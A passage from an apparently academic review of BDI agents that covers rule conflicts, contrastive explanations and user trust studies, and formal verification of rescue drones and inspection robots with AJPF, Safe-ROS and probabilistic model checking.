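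A rule set can also be free of conflicts and still have an effect that nobody wanted. Getir Yaman and colleagues' drone has three rules that apply when it starts filming near a person on a cool day. It must sound the alarm within two seconds, it must go home, and once it has sounded the alarm it must not set off for home for five minutes. The third rule is meant to stop the drone from flying with a blaring alarm towards the operators, who may be at its base. But the drone can obey all three rules and still do this if it sets off for home and sounds the alarm one second later.

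A check for conflicts would not report this, because the drone has not broken any rule. A check for harmful behaviour would report it only if someone had listed "flies home with the alarm on" as something to avoid, because the software can only search for harms that people have described.

### Whether beliefs, goals and plans are intuitive

Rodriguez and colleagues say that the BDI model is intuitive for domain experts because its concepts are the ones people already use to discuss how humans plan and act. This is plausible, since a firefighter needs no training in logic to say "she thought the road was open, so she drove towards the school". Rodriguez and colleagues also mention that the developers created the simulated residents with end users. This is better evidence than a developer's opinion that the model is intuitive, but it doesn't measure how well those users understood the agents.

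The earlier paper by Rodriguez and colleagues does include a small user study. They gave four people stories about the search drones and asked them to find the related parts of the design and code and to explain the drones' behaviour shown in short videos. For each of the two features, two people had only the user story and two also had the system stories. Among those with only the user story, one thought that a drone exploring at random was guiding rescuers, and for the other feature, one didn't recognise that a drone moving up and down was signalling a victim's position. Everyone who had the system stories described the relevant behaviour correctly.

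This suggests that the extra detail helps, but all four participants had software engineering experience and were involved in an industry project with some of the researchers. The participant who wrote the best user stories was new to agents. The same paper cites a pilot study in which TDF, a design notation for BDI agents, was easier to understand than UML, a standard notation for software design. However, UML is mainly for software engineers, so this result doesn't show that a nurse could understand TDF.

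Some more recent work has involved people from other professions, mostly on SLEEC rules. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) describes the rule language as accessible to lawyers, ethicists and regulators, but says non-technical people find the output of an earlier checking tool hard to interpret, especially the examples of how rules go wrong. It proposes using language models to help. People may therefore be able to read a requirement but not the report explaining what is wrong with it. However, Feng and colleagues' stakeholders said they understood the reports from a newer tool, which highlight the clashing words and show a short timeline of events.

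SLEEC rules contain events and measurements but no beliefs, goals or plans, so the evidence about them supports the "when, then, unless" format much more than BDI concepts. The best example of non-programmers using BDI concepts is still the Space Shuttle's mission controllers, who had technical training. Rodriguez (2024) still used the search-and-rescue drones as the example in a May 2024 talk, *Agile Approach for Agent Oriented Software Engineering*.

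One problem with the claim is that "intuitive" can refer to at least three abilities: reading a requirement, judging whether to agree with it, and noticing what is missing. A person may have one of these abilities without the others.

Reading is the ability with the most evidence behind it, but it still depends on clear names. In the bushfire criterion, the goal of attending to dependents is called `GoalInitialResponse`, the general name used in the simulator's program. A reader who understands goals still couldn't tell from this name that it involves fetching the children. Researchers could test understanding fairly easily by describing a few situations to a group of firefighters and asking what the criterion requires in each, including one where the resident goes to the dependents very late.

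A person can understand a rule and still think it is wrong. The exception for temperatures above 35 °C is clear, but a firefighter in a hot part of Australia might point out that many summer afternoons are that hot without any fire nearby, so the drone would film people without warning them. Feng and colleagues' stakeholders understood that their rules let patients disconnect the sensors monitoring their health, but still had to discuss whether this was bad.

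Agreement also means something different in a simulator, where experts accept a resident's behaviour if real residents act that way, even if it is dangerous. If many people go back for a pet, a good simulated resident should sometimes do so too. For a drone, the experts have to decide what it ought to do, often in situations that no fire crew has dealt with. Knowing how people behave in fires helps much less with that, so the experts' comfort with BDI residents may not carry over to BDI drones.

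Noticing what is missing is the hardest of the three. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the bushfire experts usually had an incomplete, high-level view of what the agents should do and hadn't thought through all the consequences. The developer knew the details and added further stories, which the experts could discuss. This worked well for the simulator, but some of the requirements came from the programmer rather than the fire experts. In a hospital, it would be risky to assume that a developer knows which patients a dosing rule doesn't suit.

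Traces can help with this because people don't have to imagine the missing case beforehand. In a simulation of the drone that flies past someone on a roof after losing its link, the trace would record that the drone saw a casualty and had no applicable plan. If no criterion covered that step, the software could flag it and a developer could show it to a watch commander. The commander might never have thought to write a requirement for it, but would easily see that the drone should have recorded the person's location. This only works if a simulated flight includes both a lost link and a casualty, so the commander should help choose the flights as well as read the results.

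## Explaining an agent's decisions to the people who rely on it

A trace that helps developers find a missing requirement can also help explain the agent's decisions after a flight. If the flood-search drone reports someone on a roof and then flies home, the incident commander may ask why it returned instead of staying with the casualty. A BDI agent's trace contains most of the answer.

### From a trace to an answer

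Two of the drone's plans cover a casualty sighting. Plan 1 is to report and hover if the battery is at least 30% and the link is working. Plan 2 is to report and return if the battery is below 30%. The trace might look like this:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:01:50 | Belief removed: battery at least 30% |
| 14:01:50 | Belief added: battery below 30% |
| 14:03:12 | Belief added: casualty on the roof of 14 Mill Lane |
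| 14:03:12 | Plan 2 selected |
| 14:03:13 | Action: report the casualty |
| 14:03:14 | Action: fly towards base |

An explainer, meaning a program that builds explanations, can work backwards through it:

1. Find the action. The drone set off for base at 14:03:14.
2. Find the plan. The action belongs to Plan 2.
3. Find the goal. Plan 2 is there to help a casualty.
4. Find the beliefs. Plan 2 was applicable because the agent believed that it had seen a casualty and that its battery was below 30%.

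The third step needs extra work from the developer. The drone's plans start from a sighting rather than a goal, so the trace contains a goal only if the developer has written one into the plan.

These steps explain why the drone returned, but the commander also asked why it didn't stay. A contrastive explanation gives the reason an agent chose one option over another. Researchers call the rejected option the foil.

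Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, build contrastive explanations by comparing two plans. Their method first finds the plan behind the action, which here is Plan 2. It then looks for a plan that contains the foil and finds Plan 1, the only one with a hover. If several plans contained it, the method would pick the one whose conditions were most like Plan 2's. Writing Pre for a plan's trigger and conditions, the next step is to list what the foil needed and the real plan did not:

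Pre(Plan 1) − Pre(Plan 2) = {battery at least 30%, link working}

For each item, the explainer searches back from the agent's choice of Plan 2 for the last event that made the item false. For the battery, this is the entry at 14:01:50. The link was working throughout, so the explainer finds no such event and leaves it out. The resulting explanation is that the drone returned because its battery had fallen below 30%, 82 seconds before it saw the casualty.

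Davies and Esfandiari tried the method on three small simulated agents but did not run a user study. One agent was a car that turned left instead of right. The explanation was that a condition for turning right was missing because the car's chosen route was not "right", which is close to saying that it turned left because it had decided not to turn right. The useful reason is a traffic report earlier in the trace, but the explainer can add it only if the trace connects the change of route to the plan that caused it.

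The method can also mislead. When the link drops during a hover, the drone has two conflicting intentions, to stay and, under Plan 3, to go home. Ex-Plan would compare Plan 3 with Plan 1, find that Plan 1 needs a working link, and answer that the drone could not stay because it had lost its link. But the drone was still committed to staying, and it moved only because of how the agent chooses between intentions. Davies and Esfandiari assume that the two plans are alternatives at the same decision, which isn't true here.

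In *AgentSpeaX*, Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues address another source of error: an agent may use the same plan many times. If a drone hovers over a casualty at 60% battery and later leaves the same casualty at 29%, an explanation without times could mix up the two decisions. Their framework attaches a time to every goal, belief and preference in an explanation. If someone asks about an action the agent never took, the answer is that it didn't take it. They have a working prototype for the agent language Jason. The framework also defines messages that let one agent ask another for its reasons, so a second drone could find out why the first had left a search area.

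### How Winikoff shortens an explanation

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, starts from an earlier method, described by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, that explains an action through desires, beliefs and "valuings", meaning preferences between options. To explain an action, the method works from the agent's goal-plan tree and collects:

- the goals above the action in the tree;
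- the conditions that made the action possible, and those whose absence ruled out other options;
- a preference for the chosen option over each option that was available but not chosen.

In the standard example, an agent can get coffee from a kitchen, from the office of a colleague, Ann, or from a shop. Using the kitchen requires a staff card, and the agent takes its own, although it could have borrowed a colleague's. The table shows the full explanation for taking its own card, and the part that remains if someone asks why it didn't take the colleague's.

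| Reason | Full | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| It wants kitchen coffee | Yes | |
| A staff card is available | Yes | |
| Ann is not in her office | Yes | |
| It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Yes | |
| It has its own card | Yes | Yes |
| It prefers its own card to a colleague's | Yes | Yes |

The contrastive version leaves out goals that both options serve and choices made above the point in the tree where the options separate. It also leaves out the conditions for earlier actions, because Winikoff assumes that people ask about the first action that surprised them. That assumption may not hold for a commander who looks at the screen only when the drone is halfway home. If the question doesn't name a foil, the method keeps every reason that would matter for at least one possible foil.

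If a developer has marked two plans as a free choice but the agent takes whichever comes first in the file, the explanation will include a preference that nobody intended.

Contrastive explanations can only be shorter than full ones. To measure how much shorter, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each and compared the two kinds of explanation for every action and every valid foil. Once the full explanation had more than ten reasons, the typical contrastive one stayed about the same length however long the full one became. This matters for a real rescue drone, whose tree would be much larger than the coffee agent's.

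### What 104 people made of the explanations

Winikoff then recruited adults through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and received 161 responses. He excluded 30 people who failed attention checks and 27 who gave inconsistent answers about trust, leaving 104. Nearly 70% of them were under 35, and none were recruited for being emergency workers.

Each person read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. About a third received full explanations, a third contrastive ones and a third none. At the end, everyone saw both kinds of explanation for each scenario and said which they preferred.

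| Outcome | Contrastive compared with full explanations |
|---|---|
| Preference | Contrastive preferred in two pancake scenarios; full preferred in one pancake and one drone scenario; no significant difference in the other two drone scenarios |
| Rated quality | No significant difference in any scenario |
| Level of detail "about right" | No significant difference in any scenario |
| Trust in the system | Higher for both systems |
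| Self-rated understanding | Higher in one pancake scenario only |
| Belief that the system acted correctly | Higher in two pancake scenarios only |

Median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone with contrastive explanations. With full explanations, it was 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drone, although a later passage in the paper swaps these two figures.

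People who got no explanation had median trust of 3.33 and 3.5 for the two systems, in both cases between the medians of the other two groups. Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, one of them about the drone, people with full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people with no explanation. Winikoff suggests that long or complex explanations may reduce trust. He also cites a health-support application for children with type 1 diabetes, where explanations made people less likely to follow its recommendations.

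Some of the positive results are weak. The result for understanding (p = 0.041) was the only significant one in six tests. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, at least one of the six would still reach significance about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95^6). The result for trust in the drone (p = 0.042) was also close to the usual 0.05 threshold.

The wording of the drone explanations raises further doubts. In one scenario, the drone has agreed to guide a first responder but heads for a charging station because its battery is low. The contrastive explanation is that it moved towards the station instead of charging because it wasn't there yet. A responder waiting for a guide would ask why the drone was leaving, and this explanation omits the low battery. Participants preferred the full explanation, which includes it. Winikoff attributes a similar result for the pancake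 robot to a contrast with an alternative that people hadn't considered, and recommends letting users name the alternative themselves.

In the other two drone scenarios, the drone has to deliver supplies, but the full explanations describe its task as guiding the first responder. This looks like a mistake in the text. It may have made the full explanations less convincing, which would exaggerate the contrastive explanations' advantage in building trust in the drone.

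Shorter explanations are probably better than longer ones if they answer the person's actual question, but an explanation can also be too short. In an earlier survey, reported in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko found evidence that a single reason was not enough and that people tended to prefer explanations that included preferences.

### What to say during an emergency

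The contrastive explanation for one of the supply scenarios has 17 words and the full one has 53. They would take about 6 and 18 seconds to say over a radio at three words a second. Winikoff's participants could read at their own speed, but a commander listening while several other people are talking may have time only for the short one.

Luckcuck and colleagues recommend giving less detail in an emergency so that the explanation doesn't take time needed to prevent harm. For the drone, "Returning, battery 22%, casualty reported" may be enough during the flight, with the full trace available at the debriefing. The short message should still include the casualty report, because the commander needs to know whether anyone has to send a boat.

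Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 students and academics about a kitchen robot that did unexpected things, such as opening the dishwasher before collecting the cups. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale roughly tripled the odds that a person wanted an explanation (the odds ratio was 3.30). The participants also rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness, out of five:

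| Content of the explanation | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| The factors that decided the action | 4.38 |
| Those factors and a further, unnecessary action | 4.06 |
| A long list of current beliefs | 3.88 |
| A long list of current intentions | 3.34 |
| The overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action itself | 1.53 |

A drone would probably do badly by this measure if it explained its return by saying that it wants to help casualties. But Luckcuck and colleagues cite two other small studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that mentioned the goal. Mentioning the goal may help more when the listener doesn't already know it. Wang and colleagues' participants had just read the robot's task, and an incident commander would know the drone's task too, but a person on a roof who sees the drone leave might not.

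Wang and colleagues' robot decides when to explain itself by checking a list of the actions a person expects after each action. If its next action is not on the list, the robot explains it and adds it, so that people don't hear the same explanation again. This could save a busy crew time, but the reason for an action may change while the action stays the same. A drone might break off one hover because of a low battery and the next because of a lost radio link. The second time, leaving a hover would already be on the list, so the crew would get no explanation of the lost link.

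### An explainer with access to everything

Luckcuck and colleagues propose building the explainer into the robot from the start. Their architecture has a "Central Executive" that contains a BDI agent, which makes the main decisions, and an explainer, which answers questions about them. All the information in the system passes through the Central Executive. Other components may communicate directly with each other to avoid delays, but they must also send the Central Executive the same information.

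An explainer can't account for events it has no record of. Suppose a drone's flight controller has its own rule to land when the battery is almost empty. If the controller doesn't send a record of this to the Central Executive, the drone will come down on a car park and the agent's trace will contain no reason for the landing.

The explainer stores raw sensor data together with the beliefs the agent drew from them. In one example, an operator asks why a rover in a nuclear waste store went to waypoint C instead of B. The explainer answers that the agent believed there was an obstacle on the way to B. It could also show a picture of the obstacle, so the operator can check whether it is there.

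The architecture also answers questions about things the robot has not done. An inspector asks, "Why can't you go to waypoint X?", where X is too close to a drum of waste. The explainer then performs a dry run:

1. It identifies the plan for going to X.
2. It triggers the agent's reasoning to test whether the agent could carry out the plan.
3. It finds the condition that prevents this.
4. It reports that X is closer to a drum than the rules allow.

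Inspectors could question the agent in a simulator before anyone connects it to a robot. For the flood-search drone, a commander could set the battery to 60%, switch off the link and ask why the drone can't stay with a casualty. The answer would be that its only plan for hovering needs a working link. The commander would then know to ask for another plan before a real flood.

A dry run tests one instruction in one situation. It also relies on the agent's beliefs, so if the rover's map shows a drum in the wrong place, the agent may agree to go somewhere dangerous. Most agents would need changes to their reasoning cycle before they could do a dry run. The paper is dated October 2022 and reports no implementation.

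### Showing progress and asking for attention

People would have fewer questions about an agent's decisions if they could see what it was doing. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* describes two additions to a BDI language called Can. The first makes tasks observable by labelling each one as pending, active, successful or failed. The original language removes a task in the same way whether it succeeded or failed, so a crew couldn't tell from the agent's state whether a search had covered the area before it ended.

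Observable tasks also have a progress estimate, which is the agent's position in its current sequence of steps divided by the length of that sequence. The event and the choice of plan each count as one step, so a drone's plan with the actions "take off", "search the district" and "land" has five steps. Once the drone has taken off, it has completed three of them, and the display shows 60% although the search hasn't begun. The estimate can also fall. In the paper's example, it drops from 75% to 40% when an action fails and the agent switches to a longer plan. The researchers acknowledge that a realistic estimate would have to consider how long each action takes.

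The second addition directs a person's attention to particular situations. A developer writes rules that create a new task whenever the agent believes something important. In the paper's example, a delivery drone lands and parks after its engine fails. Its belief that it has parked triggers a task to send its position to a human teammate, who can then collect the drone.

The researchers checked a 44-state model of this drone and proved, for example, that a task which finishes always ends up marked as successful, and that a parked drone always adopts the task of sending its position. They didn't test whether people noticed the messages or made better decisions because of them. Someone must also decide how many situations deserve an alert, since the more alerts a commander gets, the easier it is to miss one.

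*Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) reviews a related display that also shows what the robot expects to happen next. For the drone, this could be "battery reaches 30% in four minutes, then returning". A commander who sees that message can send another drone before the first one leaves, which would not be possible if the explanation came afterwards.

### From an explanation to justified trust

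The drone's explanation can match its trace exactly and still be based on a false belief. Suppose a faulty sensor shows 22% when the battery is at 60%. The agent chose Plan 2 because it believed the battery was low, so the explanation is faithful, but the drone could have stayed with the casualty.

Dennis and Oren propose a dialogue that could help find such mistakes. A person and an agent each reveal parts of their own account of what happened until they find where the accounts differ. If the commander had seen a fully charged battery go into the drone five minutes earlier, the dialogue could trace the disagreement to the battery reading. It can't establish who is right, so someone would still have to test the sensor. On a hospital ward, a pump might explain that it cut the insulin because glucose was falling fast. The nurse should also get the sensor reading, because the sensor may be wrong.

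People may accept an explanation even when they can't check it. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that refused a request for help halfway through. Half the players got only the message "I'm busy." The other half learned that the robot had to help someone leave the building first. The robot came back after 30 seconds in both cases. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 during the game:

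| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Trust still dropped with the explanation, but it recovered much better afterwards. Results from a longer questionnaire were weaker. Average trust fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and by 5.79 with it. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two falls are so similar that this is little evidence of a difference.

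The robot in the game was telling the truth, but the players couldn't see the person it was helping, so a false excuse in the same words would presumably have restored just as much trust. The study shows that an explanation can repair trust after a justified refusal, but not that people can tell when a refusal is justified.

In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted a person's memory, and participants tended to follow the robot. Many did so even when they suspected it had malfunctioned or been tampered with. This happened whether the robot gave a little information about itself or a lot. Clinicians have good reasons for wanting transparency, but it won't necessarily make patients or their families more careful.

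A study of explanations should therefore include wrong decisions as well as right ones. Suppose a commander reviews 100 decisions by a drone, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. These invented figures show how two kinds of explanation might affect what the commander accepts:

| Explanation | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 14 | 70 |
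| Persuasive | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Informative | 76 | 4 | 80 |

The commander accepts 18 wrong decisions with the persuasive explanation, compared with 4 with the informative one. A questionnaire about trust might well still rank the persuasive explanation first, because it leads to the most acceptance. Asking people which explanation they like wouldn't solve the problem either. Sado and colleagues describe research in which the explanations that people considered good did not necessarily help them predict what an agent would do.

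Winikoff's scenarios contained no intentionally wrong decisions, so lower confidence after a full explanation counted against the explanation. If the drone had left a casualty because of a faulty battery reading, the same doubt might have led someone to check the battery. The study can't show whether full explanations made people more careful or only more confused.

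## Proving properties of an agent's decisions

Explanations help people judge decisions an agent has already made, but before the flood-search drone's first flight, a fire service would also want to know whether it could ever make a particular bad decision. Testing can't settle this for an agent with trillions of possible runs. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues argue in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2019) that testing and simulation alone are not enough to certify an autonomous robot. A model checker instead explores every reachable state of a program or model to decide whether a stated property always holds.

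### What goes into the checker

GWENDOLEN is a BDI programming language, and Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is a model checker for programs written in it. AJPF needs the agent's program, an environment for the agent to run in, and a property to check.

The program being checked is the one that will control the robot. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explains that the agent runs in an interpreter written in Java, which runs on Java PathFinder, a special version of the software that executes Java programs. The ordinary version follows only one path through a program. After each path, Java PathFinder goes back to the last point where something else could have happened and follows that path too, until it has tried them all.

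Checking the real program avoids mistakes in translating it into a separate model, but according to *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, it is typically much slower than checking a model. The check takes place before the agent goes into service, so it doesn't slow the agent down in use, as Luckcuck and colleagues note in their paper on explainable robots.

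The environment is a small Java program that replaces the sensors but doesn't simulate floods or radio waves. In each cycle it randomly chooses what the agent perceives, and the checker follows every possible choice. Suppose the drone can perceive three yes-or-no facts: whether a casualty is in view, whether the battery is at least 30%, and whether the link is working. That gives 2^3 = 8 combinations per cycle and 8^5 = 32,768 sequences over five cycles. Many sequences leave the agent with the same beliefs, intentions and waiting events, and the checker needs to continue from each such state only once. It can therefore cover flights of any length, as long as the number of different states is finite.

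An environment like this also allows impossible flights, such as one where the battery recharges in mid-air. *Practical Verification* accepts them deliberately, because a property that holds whatever the agent perceives also holds for everything it could perceive in reality. If the property fails only on an impossible flight, the developer can add an assumption such as "the battery level never rises in flight" and check again. A commander who knows that crews swap batteries at a forward landing site can then see the assumption and object to it. It would be much harder to spot inside a detailed simulation.

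### Stating the property

AJPF's property language, which *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) sets out for an agent that drives a vehicle, combines statements about an agent's beliefs with standard symbols for time:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ p | p is true now and at every later moment ("always") |
| ◇ p | p is true now or at some later moment ("eventually") |
| B_drone p | The drone believes p |
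| p → q | If p is true, q is true |

The requirement "whenever the drone believes there is a casualty, it eventually reports it" becomes:

□ (B_drone casualty → ◇ B_drone reported)

If the drone acquires the belief "reported" as soon as it sends a message, the formula can hold even if its messages never arrive. The developer should therefore add the belief only when the commander's tablet acknowledges the report. If the drone sees two people, reporting the first also satisfies the formula for the second, because the drone already believes "reported". The developer can prevent this by naming the roof in both beliefs and checking the property for each roof on a small test map.

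For things the agent must avoid, *Practical Verification* replaces □ ¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens, with □ B_agent ¬bad. The paper takes the second formula to mean that the agent never believes something bad happens. Strictly, the formula requires more than that, because the agent must believe at every moment that nothing bad is happening. If "bad" means that a helicopter is nearby, a drone with no beliefs about helicopters would pass the weaker check, □ ¬B_agent bad, because it never believes that one is nearby. It would fail the stronger check because it doesn't believe that the air is clear either. A rescue service would probably want the stronger check, since a drone can pass the weaker one without looking for helicopters.

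### The drone's counterexample

When a property fails, the checker gives a counterexample, which is a run of the program that breaks it. For the drone's original three plans, the result is simple enough to work out by hand. It is the flight on which the drone loses its link with plenty of battery left and then ignores someone on a roof:

| Step | What the drone perceives | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
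| 1 | Battery at 60%, link working, nobody in view | Leaves the flight controller on its search route |
| 2 | Link lost | Selects Plan 3 and flies towards base |
| 3 | Casualty on the roof of 14 Mill Lane | Finds that neither casualty plan applies, so the event fails |
| 4 | Casualty no longer in view | Deletes the belief and keeps flying |
| 5 | At base | Has no intentions left and does nothing more |

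A checker can show that something bad can happen by finding a path to one bad state. Here it has to find a run in which the drone never reports the casualty. The counterexample can't stop at step 3, because the drone could still report the casualty later, so it must continue until the run ends or repeats itself. At step 5 the drone is on the ground with nothing to do, and it can stay that way for ever.

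A developer can read this table as an account of one flight and show it to a watch commander. Anyone who wrote out all four combinations of battery and link would find the same gap, but few people would write out every combination for an agent with dozens of conditions.

### The repair and its assumptions

The repair changes Plan 2 and adds a fourth plan:

| Plan | Triggering event | Condition | Steps |
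|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casualty seen | Battery at least 30% and link working | Report the casualty, then hover |
| 2 | Casualty seen | Battery below 30% and link working | Report the casualty, then return to base |
| 3 | Link lost | None | Return to base |
| 4 | Casualty seen | Link not working | Store the location, return to base, then report |

At step 3 of the counterexample, Plan 4 now applies. The agent stores the location as a belief that it keeps after the camera loses sight of the person. Plans 3 and 4 both send the drone home, so they don't conflict.

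Plan 2 needs the extra condition because otherwise Plans 2 and 4 would both apply when the battery is at 22% and the link is down. If the agent chose Plan 2, its report would fail, and its next move would depend on the programming language. With the condition, exactly one casualty plan applies in each of the four cases.

If the checker may still change the link at any moment, it will find another counterexample. The link can work when the agent chooses Plan 1 and drop before the agent sends the report. The property holds only under two assumptions:

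- The link holds between the agent's choice of a plan and the arrival of the report.
- A drone that flies home with a stored location reaches a base that has a link.

"Link" has to include the commander's tablet, because a report also fails if the tablet rejects it. The agent must eventually handle every sighting. If it always handled the newest event first and new events kept arriving, an older sighting could wait forever.

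The gap in the first assumption is usually short, but other intentions and waiting events can lengthen it. A developer could remove this assumption by adding a plan that treats a failed report like a lost link. No plan can remove the second assumption, because the drone may come down in the water or the flood may have cut the power at the base.

The property also leaves the conflict between hovering and returning untouched. If the link drops after the drone has reported someone and started to hover, the drone has already done what the property requires. Finding the conflict takes a different property:

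□ (B_drone link lost → ◇ B_drone at base)

If the agent always advances its older intention, the repaired plans fail this check. The counterexample is a loop in which the drone sends "hold position" forever. Despite the first proof, the developer would still need to change Plan 3 so that it drops the hover.

### Checking one part at a time

GWENDOLEN and AJPF have already been used a fair amount on robots. The survey by Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues lists case studies of a rescue scenario, satellites and pilotless aircraft. These checks cover the agent's decision-making, and engineers have to check the rest of the machine separately.

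*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) gives each part of a robot a contract and verifies the parts separately. Its GWENDOLEN agent decides which location to inspect next, and AJPF checks that the agent meets the guarantees in its contract. *Practical Verification* proposes a similar method for teams. For example, one check might prove that drone A passes every sighting to drone B, and another that B forwards every sighting it receives to the commander. If messages between them arrive, A's sightings reach the commander, and neither check has to explore all the combined states of both drones.

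The models can be small, like the 44-state model of the delivery drone that sends its position to a teammate. But such a model is little help in estimating how long a check would take for an agent with as many variables as the Daimler business system, which has about a hundred.

### Safe-ROS: a verified agent that can stop a robot

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) puts a verified BDI agent in charge of one narrow safety function. The robot, a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini, inspects nuclear waste stores and runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework for connecting robot software. Standard, unverified ROS navigation software plans the route and drives the robot. The BDI agent, written in GWENDOLEN, watches for obstacles and can overrule the navigation software.

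The safety requirement is that the robot stops immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. The agent has a single plan for this. When it believes the robot is too close to something, it sends a stop command and adds the belief "stopped". A separate program, the orchestrator, normally passes speed commands from the navigation software to the wheels. When the orchestrator receives the stop command, it sends a speed of zero instead.

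The researchers wrote the requirement in FRET, a tool that turns structured English into logic, and then checked this property with AJPF:

□ (B_agent too close → ◇ B_agent stopped)

The agent passed, but the property is weaker than the requirement in two ways. First, it replaces "immediately" with "eventually", because AJPF can't express explicit time limits. At half a metre per second, the robot covers 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so a correct decision that comes slightly late could still end in a collision. Second, the agent itself adds the belief "stopped" after sending the command, so the proof shows that the agent will send the command but not that the wheels will stop.

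The property may also be true for a trivial reason. The extract of the verification environment printed in the paper generates the percept "stopped" at random, but never "too close". If the complete environment doesn't generate "too close" either, the agent never has to react to an obstacle during the check. Developers can guard against this by also using the checker to test whether the agent never believes it is too close. That proof should fail, and its counterexample would show that the check covers the dangerous situation. Benjumea and colleagues have published their code, so outsiders can look for this problem, but they don't report how many states AJPF explored or how long it took.

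The proof for the orchestrator covers a model of it written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool. It shows that the model sends only zero speeds when the agent has requested a stop, and otherwise passes on the navigation software's commands unchanged. The real orchestrator is a Python program and may behave differently from the model. According to the paper's text, normal driving resumes when no new stop signals arrive, but in the Dafny model a stop lasts until a message cancels it.

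The researchers also tested some of what the proofs left out. In a simulated waste store, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. The agent stopped the robot so often that the researchers adjusted the navigation settings, and the agent still had to intervene several times afterwards. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit, but the paper doesn't give the number of trials.

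If the routine software drives badly in a way the agent can detect, the agent will order a stop. The agent can't respond to an obstacle that the laser scanner misses. The prototype's two systems also share a scanner, a computer and some software, so one fault could disable both. Stopping may leave the robot somewhere dangerous. For the flood-search drone, the nearest equivalent is to hover, which is safe only while the battery lasts.

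Benjumea and colleagues say that a simple hardware cut-off could do the job of their current agent. They want to move on to tasks that a cut-off couldn't do, such as guiding the robot back to a door. A BDI agent would be more useful for such tasks, but it would also have more plans to verify.

### How likely the agent is to succeed

An ordinary model checker determines only whether a system satisfies a property. Without an assumption about the link, the repaired drone fails the check, even if the link almost always holds. Probabilistic model checking instead calculates how likely a result is.

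Suppose the link is working for 80% of sightings, and 98% of reports sent over a working link get through. When the link is down, the drone delivers the stored location 95% of the time. If nothing else happens after a failed report, the commander learns of a sighting with probability 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.974. These figures are invented, but a fire service could measure the real ones and decide whether the resulting failure rate, here 26 missing reports per 1,000 sightings, is acceptable.

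This calculation involves no choices because only one casualty plan ever applies, but most agents have to choose, for example, which intention to advance. *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents*, by Archibald, Calder and colleagues, therefore translates a BDI program into a Markov decision process. In each state, the agent has a set of possible next steps, and each step has possible outcomes with stated probabilities. A strategy is a rule that settles every choice. The checker can calculate the highest and lowest probability of success over all strategies and produce the best one.

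The example is a robot that must wrap two products before they spoil and then move them to storage. Wrapping and moving each fail 10% of the time with a premium bag and 30% of the time with a cheap bag. The robot can use a cheap bag only if it starts early enough.

| Strategy | Probability that both products succeed |
|---|---|
| Worst possible | 0 |
| Best possible | 0.6561 |
| Best that uses at least one cheap bag | 0.3969 |
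| Best that uses two cheap bags | 0 |

The best strategy succeeds with probability 0.9^4, because four steps must succeed and each has a 90% chance. With one cheap bag, the probability is 0.9^2 × 0.7^2. The worst strategy fails because the robot can waste so much time that something spoils.

The same paper describes an even simpler agent, a rover that must do an experiment at each of two sites and whose movements always succeed. With the best strategy, the rover always completes both experiments. But in the worst case, it drives to site 1, switches to its other task before doing the experiment, drives to site 2, and switches back. The language discards failed plans, so the rover can eventually run out of them. Like the drone's plans for hovering and returning, neither task's plans look dangerous by themselves.

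The rover's printed program also seems to contain a mistake. One plan for the experiment at site 2 has the rover drive there and then perform the experiment for site 1. The program is only 16 lines long, which suggests that people can overlook mistakes even in very short programs.

In a longer article, Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative modelling and analysis of BDI agents*, gave a similar packing robot several ways of choosing its next task and left its program unchanged:

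| How the agent chooses its next task | Probability that both products succeed |
|---|---|
| Always the most urgent | 0 |
| In order of arrival | 0 |
| One step of each in turn | 0 |
| At random, favouring urgent products | 0.06 |
| The same, but only unpacked, unspoiled products count as urgent | 0.51 |
| The same, but also allowing for the steps still needed | 0.97 |

If the robot always chooses the most urgent product, it finishes one product while the other spoils. Changing how the robot chose between plans raised the best result only from 0.97 to 0.98. The supplier of such an agent should therefore have to disclose both the plans and the function that chooses between intentions.

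The designer chose all the failure rates in these examples, and the model counts time in agent steps instead of seconds. A real project would need measured values and should repeat the calculation with worse ones. When the researchers raised the cheap wrapping's failure rate from 10% to 90%, the best strategy's chance of success fell by no more than 20%. Under the most-urgent-first rule, the same change cut the chance of saving just the first product from over 90% to below 40%. A good strategy can therefore make an agent less sensitive to a wrong estimate.

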